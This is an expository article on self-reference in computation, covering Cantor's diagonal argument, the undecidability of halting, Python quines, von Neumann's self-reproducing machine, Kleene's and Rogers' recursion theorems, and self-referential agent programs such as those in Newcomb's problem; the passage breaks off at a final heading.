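# How programs can refer to themselves: diagonalization, recursion theorems and self-referential agents

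## Programs as data and the diagonal argument

In the theory of computation, self-reference means that a program computes with its own source code. The basic results date from the 1930s, before programmable electronic computers existed. Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic about its own unprovability in 1931. In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program for any computing task can use its own source code. Since about 2010 some decision theorists have used these results to describe agents, which are programs that choose an action in a world containing copies of them or predictors of their behavior.

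A program cannot store its own full text verbatim in a quoted string, because the program is always longer than the string. If a program is 500 characters long, a string holding its text takes up all 500, leaving no room for the quotation marks or for an instruction that uses the string. Lengthening the string lengthens the program by the same amount. The string would also have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

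The counting argument rules out only programs that store their whole text. A program can instead store something shorter than itself and compute the rest. Fenner (2024) stresses in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that a self-referential machine computes its own description during the first part of its run, rather than starting with it on the tape. Quines are programs that compute their own source code, print it and stop. All such constructions treat program texts as ordinary data.

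### Codes, functions and interpreters

A program is a finite string of symbols, so it can serve as an input to a program. Logicians usually number these strings and call a program's number e its *code*, or *index*. The function that the program computes is written φ_e. The choice of numbering matters little. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones 2013) lists natural numbers, Turing-machine tables, lambda expressions and the nested lists of the language Lisp among the forms that researchers have used for programs. A code identifies a program's text, and programs with different texts can compute the same function. For example, a program can be padded with instructions that add a number and then subtract it again, so every computable function has infinitely many codes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* points out.

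Some programs run forever on some inputs. A *partial* computable function may therefore have no value on some inputs, while a *total* one has a value on every input. For partial functions f and g, f(x) ≃ g(x) means that both sides have the same value or that neither has one. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, dates the first explicit use of partial functions in the field to his 1938 paper, which contains the recursion theorem.

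One of the programs is a *universal interpreter* U, which takes a code e and an input x and does whatever program e does on x, so that U(e,x) ≃ φ_e(x). *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) described the first machine of this kind. A Python interpreter written in Python is a modern example. In Kleene's version, U goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, treating each as a possible record of a complete run of program e on input x. It checks each record step by step against the program's instructions, stops at the first correct one and reads off the output. Every check finishes, but if program e never halts on x, there is no correct record to find, and U searches forever without giving an output.

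The other tool is an operation S that writes an input into a program's text. Given the code p of a program with two inputs, and a value x, it returns the code of a program with one input. Kleene's *s-m-n theorem* establishes that a total computable S exists such that, for q = S(p,x),

φ_q(y) ≃ φ_p(x,y) for every y.

The name comes from the general case, in which S fixes m inputs and leaves n open. In a simple notation close to the one Jones uses:

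```
p:         read x, y;  out := x * y;  write out
S(p, 7):   read y;  x := 7;  out := x * y;  write out
```

S edits the text of p. It removes x from the list of inputs, inserts an assignment and copies the rest. Because S never runs p, it returns an answer even when p would loop forever. Jones writes out such an editor in a language without tests or loops.

The inserted value can be a number like 7, but it can also be the text of a program, including p itself. S(p,p) is then a program that contains a complete quotation of p. This causes no infinite regress, because S(p,p) is longer than p and quotes only p. To prove the recursion theorem, we choose p so that S(p,p) can compute its own full text from this quotation.

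### Cantor's table

Georg Cantor found the diagonal argument in the late nineteenth century, as a proof that some infinite collections are larger than others. Take a list of sequences of 0s and 1s and write one sequence in each row:

| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| row 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
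| flipped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0, 1. Changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0 gives 1, 0, 1, 0. This new sequence differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1, and so on, so it is not in the table. With four rows this is unsurprising, since there are sixteen sequences of length four and the table holds only four. But the same method works for a table with infinitely many rows and columns. If the flipped diagonal were row n of such a table, its entry in column n would have to equal its own opposite, which is impossible, so no list, even an infinite one, contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s.

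Cantor's own version, which Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* reprints in translation, did not need a list. Cantor considered all functions that assign 0 or 1 to each number between 0 and 1, and supposed that those same numbers could label all the functions. He then constructed a function whose value at each x differs from that of the function labelled x.

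### No program decides halting

Now let row e list the outputs of program e on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that every program has a row. To flip the diagonal, a program can take input x, use U to run program x on x, and return 1 if the result is 0 and 0 if it is anything else. Cantor's argument would rule out a row for this program if every cell held an output, but some cells are blank because program x can run forever on input x, leaving no output to flip.

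Suppose, however, that there were a halting tester, a total program H that returns 1 on input (e,x) if program e halts on x, and 0 if it does not. Then the blanks would not block the diagonal argument. Let g be the program that, on input x, first computes H(x,x). If the result is 0, g returns 1. If the result is 1, program x halts on x, so g runs it and flips its output. Since g is a program, it has a code j. It halts on every input, including j, so H(j,j) is 1 and g(j) is the flipped value of φ_j(j). But φ_j(j) is g(j), so g(j) would have to equal its own flip. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

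*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the shorter version that textbooks usually give, which does not need the interpreter. Let q be a program that takes a program x as input and computes H(x,x). If the answer is 1, q loops forever; if it is 0, q halts. When q is run on its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt. The proof does not require q to refer to itself, because whoever runs q supplies its text as input.

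Hamkins and Nenu ask whether Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, and their answer is a qualified yes. Turing's machines are meant to print digits forever, and the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper. He diagonalized over the machines that print infinitely many digits to show that no program can identify them, which is a harder problem than halting. A second problem in the paper, whether a machine ever prints a given symbol, is equivalent to halting. The familiar argument appears in a 1952 book by Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu also trace the difficulty to programs that run forever without repeating themselves. If a program halts, anyone who waits will see it halt, and if it is stuck in a repeating loop, an observer can detect its return to an earlier configuration.

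### What happens when the diagonal has no answer

Without H, the diagonal construction still yields a perfectly good program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the function d(x) ≃ U(x,x) + 1, which adds one to whatever program x returns on x. This d is partial computable, so it has a code j, and

d(j) ≃ φ_j(j) + 1 ≃ d(j) + 1.

No number equals itself plus one, so d(j) has no value and both sides of the equation are undefined. To compute d(j), the program starts the interpreter on program j with input j. Program j is d, so the interpreted program also starts an interpreter on program j with input j. This repeats forever, so the run never reaches the instruction "add one".

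Treating "no answer" as an ordinary third value alongside 0 and 1 would not block the diagonal argument. Yanofsky discusses a similar attempt to repair the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") by classing such sentences as meaningless, neither true nor false. The paradox returns with a sentence that calls itself false or meaningless. In the table, this corresponds to changing "true" to "false" and both "false" and "meaningless" to "true". Every value changes, so Cantor's argument still applies. Non-termination does block the argument, because no program can make the corresponding change. A program that returned 1 whenever the interpreter was going to run forever would contain a halting tester.

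In 1933 Kleene's teacher, Alonzo Church, proposed that the λ-definable functions, which turned out to be the same as Turing's, are all the functions that an algorithm can compute. Kleene tried to refute this by diagonalizing out of the class. He soon realised that "the diagonalization cannot be done effectively", and became a supporter of Church's thesis overnight. To get a total function outside the class, one would first have to list the total functions in it, and no algorithm can separate those from the partial ones.

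The *primitive recursive* functions are, roughly, those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. They are all total, and a computer can list them, so their diagonal function is defined everywhere and lies outside the class. An interpreter for primitive recursive programs exists, but it is not itself primitive recursive. More generally, if every program in a language halts, and the language can at least copy an input and add one, then it cannot express its own interpreter. A language with these basic operations can therefore interpret itself only if some of its programs fail to halt.

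### An agent inside the world it acts on

Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, is the example that decision theorists most often write as a program. The philosopher Robert Nozick restated it in a guest contribution to Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*. Box 1 contains $1,000, and box 2 contains $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box 2. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and put the million in box 2 if and only if it forecast that you would take that box alone. The argument for taking only box 2 is that people who do so almost certainly get the million, while people who take both almost certainly get $1,000. Taking only box 2 has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The argument for taking both is that the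 million is already in box 2 or it is not, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 would have taken only box 2 and 37 would have taken both.

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turned the story into two deterministic programs. The *agent program* agent() returns 1 for "only the second box" or 2 for "both boxes". The *world program* world() calls the agent and returns the payoff, and the source code of both is available to the agent. Slightly rewritten, the world program is:

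```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the act. Both calls run the same program, so they return the same value. If agent() returns 1, world() returns 1,000,000, and if agent() returns 2, world() returns 1,000. The other two outcomes in Nozick's story, $1,001,000 and nothing, require a wrong prediction, so they cannot occur here.

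The central point of Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) is that world() takes no inputs, so its text already determines what it returns and the agent has no separate input to set. Nesov also replaces the first call with agent2(), a predictor whose text may look nothing like the agent's but which computes the same output. Searching the source code for the agent's name would then find the agent's action but miss the prediction, although the payoff depends on both.

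If a is the action that agent() returns, the payoff depends on a both directly and through the prediction. If the agent chooses its action by analysing world(), then a also depends on facts about the payoff, which depend on a. The definition therefore has the form a = F(a), a *cyclic decision equation*. One has to solve this equation rather than just evaluate the right-hand side, as one can with a = 3 + 4, and it may have one solution, several or none. For example, if the two actions are relabelled 0 and 1 and the predictor is perfect, an agent that works out the forecast and conforms to it must satisfy a = a, which holds for both actions, while an agent that works it out and defies it must satisfy a = 1 − a, which holds for neither.

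Solving such an equation also differs from running a program that embodies it. Two of Fenner's exercises concern programs that use the recursion theorem to obtain their own text and then run it. One returns whatever result it gets, and the other returns the opposite. The second never halts, as one would expect when the equation has no solution. The first never halts either, although either answer would solve its equation.

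## How a program can print its own source code

A quine consists of a quoted text and an instruction, and the text is a copy of the instruction. The instruction prints the text twice, first inside quotation marks, which reproduces the quoted text, and then without them, which reproduces the instruction.

### Building a quine in Python

We can start with a program that stores a text under the name t and prints it:

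```
t = 'print(t)'
print(t)
```

The output is `print(t)`, which is line 2 of the source. Line 1 is missing, but it consists only of `t = ` and the text in quotation marks, so the program can compute it from t. Python's function `repr` returns a string in the form in which a programmer would type it, including the quotation marks. With an instruction that uses `repr`, the program becomes

```
t = 'print(t)'
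print('t =', repr(t)); print(t)
```

and its output is

```
t = 'print(t)'
print(t)
```

Now line 1 is right and line 2 is wrong, because line 2 of the source has grown and t still holds the old version. To repair this, we copy the new line 2 into t:

```
t = "print('t =', repr(t)); print(t)"
print('t =', repr(t)); print(t)
```

The outer quotation marks are now double because the text contains single ones, and `repr` also puts double quotation marks around such text. This repair does not require another one, because line 2 refers to the text by the name t. Line 2 therefore stays the same whatever the text is, and the copy of it in line 1 stays correct.

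When the program runs, line 1 stores the 31 characters between the double quotation marks in t. The two instructions in line 2 then print the following:

| Instruction | Output | Same as |
|---|---|---|
| `print('t =', repr(t))` | `t = "print('t =', repr(t)); print(t)"` | line 1 |
| `print(t)` | `print('t =', repr(t)); print(t)` | line 2 |

The tutorial *(1 of 7) Quine* reaches the same program, with a longer variable name, after a similar series of failed attempts. The stored text has 31 characters and the whole program has 69, including the line break. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) describes this as compression and decompression.

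Many published quines use a template instead. *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives this one:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The text s contains the placeholder `%r`, and the expression `s % s` replaces it with s itself in quotation marks. The code `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. This program also uses its text twice, as the template and as the text inserted into it.

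### Computing with the source instead of printing it

A small change lets the program assemble its source in a variable before doing anything with it:

```
t = "me = 't = ' + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; print(me)"
me = 't = ' + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; print(me)
```

Here `+` joins strings and `chr(10)` is the line break. After the first instruction of line 2, the variable `me` contains the complete text of the program. The program prints `me`, but it could do anything else that a program can do with a string. If we replace `print(me)` with `print(len(me))` in both lines, the program prints 109, its own length in characters. If we use `print(me[::-1])` instead, it prints its source backwards, starting with `)]1-::[em(tnirp`. Giving a program its own source in this way is called *quining*. *Self Aware Programs* describes a program that compares the length of its source with the length of its input.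 If the source is longer, the program prints it in reverse; otherwise it prints the collected works of Shakespeare.

We have to make each change in both lines. If we put `len` into line 2 only, the program prints 99, the length of the old version, although the new one has 104 characters. Python reports no error, because `me` is an ordinary string. It matches the program's text only if line 1 quotes line 2 correctly.

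These examples use Python features such as `repr`, but the proof of Kleene's recursion theorem in the next section shows that the technique does not depend on them.

### Length and quotation marks

Every character of line 2 appears again in line 1. If line 2 has n characters, the program has 2n + 7, where the 7 extra characters are `t = `, two quotation marks and a line break. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, treat this doubling as a general feature of self-referential systems, since anyone who adds a function has to write it into both parts. But the doubling comes from the layout, and a program can avoid it if the language includes an interpreter for itself. Python's `exec` runs a string as code, so the instruction can stay inside the quotation marks:

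```
t = "me = 't = ' + repr(t) + chr(10) + 'exec(t)'; print(me)"
exec(t)
```

This program has 68 characters, compared with 99 for the earlier version, and adding a task of k characters usually lengthens it by only k. *Quine Programs*, a collection of examples in many languages, calls a similar JavaScript program "really close to cheating". The objection seems weak here, because `exec` only runs the text it is given and does not provide the program with its own source code. Even the first layout may double the text only in print. Jones points out that a computer can store the repeated parts once and refer to them from several places, so the program takes up much less room in memory.

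Quotation marks are the main practical difficulty. In a language without a function like `repr`, the program has to add the marks itself, and the instruction that does so must not contain a mark that would end the quoted text too early. The classic quine in C avoids this by passing the number 34, the character code of the double quotation mark, to the printing function. In Python, if line 2 contains both kinds of quotation mark or a backslash, `repr` inserts extra backslashes, and line 1 must contain the same ones in the same places. Instead of working them out by hand, we can type line 1 in any form that gives t the right value and run the program once, and its output will be a correct quine. Python's `print` also adds a line break at the end, so the source file must end with one too.

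### Programs that look up their own source

A Python program can print its source much more simply by opening its own file:

```
print(open(__file__).read())
```

A Python program can print its own source by opening the file named in `__file__` and printing its contents. In the old language GW-BASIC, the command `LIST` displays the current program, so the one-line program `10 LIST` prints itself. *Self Aware Programs* notes that every longer program beginning with this line does too. Quine writers count both methods as cheating. According to *Quine Programs*, a quine may not "step outside itself" by printing its file or using the language's introspective functions.

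Whether a program reads its source from a file or computes it matters for agents and predictors, because a program that opens its file depends on its surroundings to supply the right text. Suppose a predictor in the file `predictor.py` holds an agent's source code in a string and runs it with `exec` to see what the agent will do. During that run, `__file__` normally still refers to `predictor.py`. An agent that tries to open its own file would therefore read the predictor's source and mistake it for its own, so it might act differently in the simulation than in reality. An agent that uses quining computes the same text in both cases, since the text comes from its own code.

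A language can also give programs their source code directly. Jones describes a language in which Amtoft and colleagues added a constant, written `*`, whose value is the text of the running program. This takes little work if an interpreter runs every program, because the interpreter already has the text. They added the constant for speed. When they used Kleene's construction to compute factorials, the interpreter interpreted itself, one level deeper for each step, so the running time grew exponentially. With the constant, and a call that passed a program back to the interpreter already running, the time grew only linearly. Jones still finds the extension inelegant, and it slows down every program, since all of them must run under an interpreter. The constant does not let programs compute anything new, because they can already get the same text by quining.

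### Von Neumann's machine and Quine's sentence

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann faced a mechanical version of the length problem. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, and also the equipment to carry out the description. It should therefore always be more complicated than whatever it builds, and yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves. In lectures given in December 1949 and later printed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann described a machine with three parts that can do the same:

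- The constructor A takes a coded description of any machine X and builds X from loose parts, using up the description in the process.
- The copier B takes a description and produces two copies of it.
- The control C first has B copy the description of X, then has A build X from one copy, and finally attaches the other copy to X and releases both.

If desc(X) stands for the description of X, the machine A + B + C with desc(X) attached produces X with desc(X) attached. When X is A + B + C itself, the machine with desc(A + B + C) attached produces A + B + C with desc(A + B + C) attached, which is a copy of the original. The parent loses its description and cannot reproduce again, but it would keep one if B made three copies instead of two.

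"This is not a vicious circle," von Neumann told the audience, because the definitions of A, B and C apply to any X and do not mention the particular X chosen afterwards. Line 2 of the Python quine likewise works with any text in `t`. `repr(t)` copies the description without interpreting it, as B does, and `print(t)` turns the description into the thing described, as A does. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use of the description as the step that avoids an infinite regress.

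Von Neumann also considered a machine that would inspect an object and copy it directly, much like a program that opens its own file. He preferred to work from a description because it is a linear chain and easy to copy, while a machine's parts connect in all directions and are hard to go through one by one. A description can also include an extra part D, unrelated to reproduction. The machine then builds D along with each copy of itself, as a quined program can do some other task with its source. A random change in the description of D passes to later generations, while a change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Before his death in 1957, von Neumann worked out one detailed design on a grid of square cells. A single machine with its description would have filled about 200,000 cells, and the first computer implementation, somewhat simplified,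 did not appear until 1995.

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine used the same construction in English in a 1961 lecture on paradoxes. Some philosophers had objected that the words "this sentence" in "This sentence is false" refer to nothing. Replacing them with a quotation of the sentence they refer to gives "'This sentence is false' is false", which is about the shorter sentence inside it, not about itself. In *The Ways of Paradox*, Quine (1976) answers with a sentence that doesn't use the word "this". It consists of the phrase "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" written twice, the first time in quotation marks. The sentence means that writing the phrase twice in this way produces a false sentence. But the sentence produced is that same sentence, so it is true if and only if it is false.

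The paradox comes from the word "falsehood" and not from the self-reference. With a harmless property in its place, the same construction gives a sentence that is simply true:

> "Has eighteen words when appended to its own quotation" has eighteen words when appended to its own quotation.

The quoted half of the sentence corresponds to line 1 of the Python program, and the unquoted half corresponds to line 2. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter named quines after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Tychonievich (2012) describes quining as a way to create self-reference without a word for "self" or "this".

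### An agent that recognizes its own source

An agent can use quining to find out whether a text it receives is its own source code. We only need to replace the last instruction of the earlier program:

```
t = "me = 't = ' + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; agent = lambda s: 1 if s == me else 0"
me = 't = ' + repr(t) + chr(10) + t; agent = lambda s: 1 if s == me else 0
```

`lambda s:` defines a function with input s. Calling `agent(s)` returns 1 if s is the exact text of these two lines, and 0 otherwise. Jones calls such a program self-recognising. The *Narcissist* entry on Esolang, a wiki about experimental programming languages, traces the idea to Jasvir Nagra in 2005 and, independently, to Chris Pressey in 2007. CliqueBot, described in a later section, uses this comparison to decide whether to cooperate with another program.

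The agent compares two strings without running either, so it always returns an answer, even if s is the text of a program that never halts. For the same reason, it recognizes only exact copies of its source. If someone adds a space or renames a variable, the agent returns 0 for the altered text, even though the altered program may behave the same way.

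## Kleene's recursion theorem and Rogers' fixed-point theorem

Kleene's recursion theorem generalizes quining in two ways. It holds in every ordinary programming language, and it covers every task that a program could carry out on its own source code. Suppose a computable function f(x,y) describes the task, where x stands for the source code and y for any other input. Then some program e satisfies

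φ_e(y) ≃ f(e,y) for every y.

For example, f(x,y) = x gives a quine, and letting f(x,y) be 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise gives a self-recognizing program.

Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines of a short 1938 paper about notations for infinite ordinal numbers. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, reports that when some of Kleene's students asked how he had found the proof, he said he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. Moschovakis suspects that he was joking. According to Terwijn (2024), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory*, Kleene first found the argument in Church's lambda calculus, where any function can take any function as input, including itself. Given a function F, let W be the function that takes x to F(x(x)). Then W(W) = F(W(W)), so F leaves W(W) unchanged. The version for programs uses S(x,x) in place of x(x).

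### The proof

The function that takes x and y to f(S(x,x),y) is computable, because a program can first compute S(x,x) and then apply f. Let d be the code of a program that does this:

φ_d(x,y) ≃ f(S(x,x),y) for all x and y.

Now insert d into its own text and call the result e, so that e = S(d,d). For every y,

| Equality | Reason |
|---|---|
| φ_e(y) ≃ φ_d(d,y) | the s-m-n theorem, since e = S(d,d) |
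| φ_d(d,y) ≃ f(S(d,d),y) | the choice of d, with x = d |
| f(S(d,d),y) ≃ f(e,y) | e = S(d,d) |

so φ_e(y) ≃ f(e,y), which completes the proof. The definition of d isn't circular, because it mentions neither d nor e. If f has no value for the inputs e and y, then program e runs forever on y.

In the notation used earlier for S, the two programs look like this:

```
d:        read x, y;  x := S(x, x);  out := f(x, y);  write out
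S(d, d):  read y;  x := "d";  x := S(x, x);  out := f(x, y);  write out
```

Here `"d"` stands for the whole text of d in quotation marks, and `out := f(x, y)` for the instructions of some program that computes f. When S(d,d) runs, x first holds the text of d. The instruction `x := S(x, x)` replaces this with the text of S(d,d), which is the program now running, and the remaining instructions apply f to it. Each part has a counterpart in the Python program that assembled its source in the variable `me`:

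| Kleene's proof | Python program |
|---|---|
| `x := "d"` | line 1, which stores the quoted text in `t` |
| `x := S(x, x)` | `me = 't = ' + repr(t) + chr(10) + t` |
| `out := f(x, y)` | `print(me)`, or whatever else the program does with `me` |
| d | the text in `t`, which is also line 2 |
| e = S(d,d) | the whole program |

S puts a quotation of d into the new program, as `repr(t)` does in the quine, and copies the instructions of d after it, as the final `t` does.

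Fenner writes out a program that takes the code of any program for f and returns e. A programmer using the theorem can therefore write as if the finished program's code were already available, and let a compiler supply it.

Fenner uses this freedom to prove that no program can find the shortest equivalent of every program. Such a program would let us list infinitely many programs, each the shortest that computes its function. Let e be a program that computes the length of its own source, finds the first program m on the list that is longer than e, and runs m on its input. Then e computes the same function as m but is shorter, which contradicts m being the shortest.

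The theorem can also be used to define functions recursively, which is how it got its name. Let f(x,y) be 1 if y = 0, and y · U(x,y−1) otherwise. The resulting program e computes the factorial by running its own code in the interpreter U to get φ_e(y−1), then multiplying by y. Jones points out that this gives recursion even to Turing machines, which have no instruction for it. The proof of the theorem does not use U, although this f does.

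### Rogers' theorem

The logician Hartley Rogers popularized a second form of the theorem in a 1967 textbook. It concerns a total computable transformation T that takes the code of any program and returns the code of a program. T might insert a line, delete every loop or replace the program altogether. Rogers' fixed-point theorem guarantees that some program e behaves exactly like its own transformed version:

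φ_e(y) ≃ φ_t(y) for every y, where t = T(e).

To derive this from Kleene's theorem, let f(x,y) ≃ U(T(x),y). This f is computable, since T always returns a code and the interpreter can run it. Kleene's theorem then provides a program e with

φ_e(y) ≃ f(e,y) ≃ U(T(e),y) ≃ φ_t(y).

Program e computes its own code, applies T to that code to get the program T(e), and runs T(e) on its input, so e behaves like T(e).

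For the other direction, take any computable f(x,y) and let p be the code of a program for it. Let T(x) = S(p,x), which is p with x written in as its first input. Rogers' theorem provides a program e that behaves like S(p,e), so

φ_e(y) ≃ φ_p(e,y) ≃ f(e,y),

which is Kleene's theorem. We used the interpreter to get from Kleene's theorem to Rogers', and substitution to get back.

Rogers' theorem also has a short direct proof, given in *What is the Recursion Theorem?*. Let g(x) be the code of a program that, on input y, runs program x on input x, applies T to the result and runs the program with that code on y. The function g is total because computing g(x) only requires writing this program, not running it. Let n be a code of g. On input y, program g(n) runs program n on input n, which gives g(n), then applies T and runs program T(g(n)) on y. Programs g(n) and T(g(n)) therefore behave the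 same, so g(n) is a fixed point. Running program x on input x corresponds to the diagonal of the table in the halting proof.

### Behavior stays the same, text may not

Rogers' theorem guarantees a program e that computes the same function as T(e), but not that e = T(e). For example, T(n) = n + 1 leaves no number unchanged, yet *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) notes that some neighboring codes compute the same function, φ_e = φ_(e+1). Weber, in *The Recursion Theorem*, notes that the codes m and 2m also compute the same function for some m. Such coincidences can be trivial. If we number all strings of symbols and treat those with syntax errors as programs that never halt, any two neighboring strings with errors compute the same function.

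Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, states the theorem as a slogan: "Every computable syntactic program transformation has a semantic fixed point." The transformation T works on program texts, so it may treat two programs differently even if they compute the same function. In an example that Kavvos calls "daft", T adds one to every even code and subtracts one from every odd code, so it swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. By Rogers' theorem, the two programs in at least one of these pairs compute the same function.

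It follows that no program can change the behavior of every program it receives. A halting tester would make this possible. If program n halts on input 0, we would replace it with a program that never halts. Otherwise, we would replace it with a program that returns 0. Terwijn describes a partial converse by Marat Arslanov. If a program can list the members of a set of numbers, and access to that set lets us compute a transformation without fixed points, then access to the set also lets us solve the halting problem.

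### Three transformations of an agent

Suppose an agent program reads an input y, perhaps a description of its situation, and returns action 0 or action 1. The following transformations all take such a program x and return another:

- C ignores x and returns the code of a fixed program that always chooses action 1.
- I returns x unchanged.
- R returns a program that runs x on y and then returns the other action. To cover every case, let this program return 1 if x returns 0, and 0 if x returns anything else.

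All three functions are total. R only adds a few instructions around the text of x, so it returns a code even when x runs forever.

The fixed points of C are the programs that return 1 on every input, whatever their text and however they compute the result. The program from the proof of Rogers' theorem does this indirectly. It computes its own source and passes it to C, which ignores it, and then runs the constant program that C returns.

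Every program is a fixed point of I, so Rogers' theorem is trivially true here and places no restriction on e. But the proof builds a particular program, the one from Fenner's exercise that runs its own code and never halts. If it halted after n steps, the interpreter would have to simulate all n steps in fewer than n steps, because part of the run happens before the interpreter starts. This is impossible if simulating each step takes at least one step.

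For R, a fixed point e must satisfy

φ_e(y) ≃ the opposite of φ_e(y).

If e returned 0 on some input, R(e) would return 1 on that input. If e returned anything else, R(e) would return 0. Either way, e and R(e) would behave differently, so e never returns anything on any input. This holds for every fixed point of R, because the argument uses only the fact that e and R(e) behave the same. Conversely, every program x that never returns anything is a fixed point of R, since R(x) waits forever for x's output. Rogers' theorem guarantees that a program with the required behavior exists, but that behavior may be to run forever.

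A time limit changes the result. Let R′(x) be a program that runs x for at most 1,000 steps, then returns the other action if x finishes and 0 if it does not. The program e from the proof runs R′(e), which runs e for up to 1,000 steps. By the same counting argument as for I, e cannot finish within that limit, so R′(e) returns 0 instead of reversing e's action, and e returns 0 too.

### Fixed points that behave differently

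Every transformation T has infinitely many fixed points. Weber's proof idea is to show that, for any number N, T has a fixed point larger than N. Since there are infinitely many computable functions, some program c computes none of the functions φ_0, …, φ_N. Let T′ be the transformation that returns c for every code up to N and agrees with T on larger codes. T′ has a fixed point, which cannot be any of 0, …, N, because T′ sends those codes to c, and c computes a different function from each of them. The fixed point is therefore larger than N, where T′ and T agree, so it is also a fixed point of T.

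Kleene's equation also has infinitely many solutions, since we can pad d with useless instructions before inserting it into itself. These solutions can behave differently. For example, let f(x,y) be 1 if the text x has more than a million characters, and 0 otherwise. A short agent that satisfies φ_e(y) ≃ f(e,y) returns 0, and one with enough padding returns 1, even though both apply the same rule to their own source code.

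When T depends only on what a program does and not on its text, Kleene's *first* recursion theorem, which he published in 1952, gives the *least* fixed point, a function that has a value only where every fixed point has that same value. For I and R, the least fixed point is the function with no values. To tell the two theorems apart, people now often call the 1938 theorem the second recursion theorem, a name that Moschovakis traces to Rogers.

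The program from the 1938 construction does not always compute the least fixed point, even for I. Suppose we add a special case to the interpreter so that it immediately returns 1 when given e, the program that the construction builds for I. Since e only runs its own code in the interpreter, it now returns 1 on every input. The interpreter is still correct, because its output for e matches what e returns. The new interpreter has to contain or compute the code of e, and e contains the interpreter, but the recursion theorem allows this. Any behavior of e satisfies the equation φ_e(y) ≃ φ_e(y), so what e does depends on how the interpreter is written.

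### Two programs that refer to each other

Fenner also proves a version for two programs, which goes back to the logician Raymond Smullyan. For any computable f and g, there are programs r and s such that, for every y,

φ_r(y) ≃ f(r,s,y) and φ_s(y) ≃ g(r,s,y).

Each program can use both source codes. The proof is Kleene's with twice as many quotations. Let S(p,u,v) be the program p with u and v written in as its first two inputs. Choose a and b so that

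φ_a(u,v,y) ≃ f(S(u,u,v), S(v,u,v), y)

φ_b(u,v,y) ≃ g(S(u,u,v), S(v,u,v), y)

and set r = S(a,a,b) and s = S(b,a,b). Then

φ_r(y) ≃ φ_a(a,b,y) ≃ f(S(a,a,b), S(b,a,b), y) = f(r,s,y),

and the same calculation with b and g gives φ_s(y) ≃ g(r,s,y). Programs r and s each contain quotations of a and b, from which they compute both complete texts. Fenner's exercise on the theorem asks for a program that prints the source of a second program, which in turn recognizes the source of the first.

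Kleene's original theorem gives a shorter proof. It lets us write one program e that takes an extra input, 0 or 1, and computes its own code. From this code, the program computes S(e,0) and S(e,1). It then applies f to these two codes and y if the extra input is 0, and applies g to them if it is 1. Then r = S(e,0) and s = S(e,1) satisfy both equations. The same method works for any finite number of programs if the extra input can take more values.

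Rogers' theorem also has a two-program version. For any total computable transformations f and g that map pairs of programs to programs, there are programs r and s such that r behaves like f(r, s) and s behaves like g(r, s). Suppose f(r, s) runs s and returns the same action, while g(r, s) runs r and returns the opposite action. Then any action r returned would have to be both the same as s's action and its opposite, so neither program ever returns one. If instead f(r, s) copies s's action and g(r, s) copies r's, any two programs with the same behavior satisfy the equations, including two that always return 0 and two that always return 1.

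### Languages in which every program halts

Kleene's proof requires only that a language can compute S and pass the result to the program for f. Languages in which every program halts can meet these conditions. The s-m-n operation is primitive recursive, as Weber mentions, so the construction works for programs whose loops all have a fixed number of repetitions. Jones carries it out in TINY, the language mentioned earlier that has no tests or loops, where each program takes the same number of steps whatever its input. If such a language can compute f, then e is also a program in that language and therefore halts on every input.

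Rogers' theorem fails in these languages. In any halting-only language where we can add instructions that reverse an action, the transformation R is a counterexample. R is easy to compute, since it copies x and changes the end of it. Every program x in such a language returns something on every input, and R(x) always returns something else, so R has no fixed point. TINY has no tests, so it cannot reverse an action in this way, but a transformation that wraps the output of x in a one-item list also has no fixed point, because no finite list is its own only item.

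The derivation of Rogers' theorem fails at the function f(x,y) ≃ U(T(x),y), which requires an interpreter that these languages cannot express. *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (2007) makes the same distinction and points out that no universal function is available for classes of total functions, such as those that complexity theorists define by limiting computing time. An agent in a halting-only language can therefore contain its own source code and always returns an action, but it has no general way to run the programs it reads, including its own.

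### Numberings without fixed points

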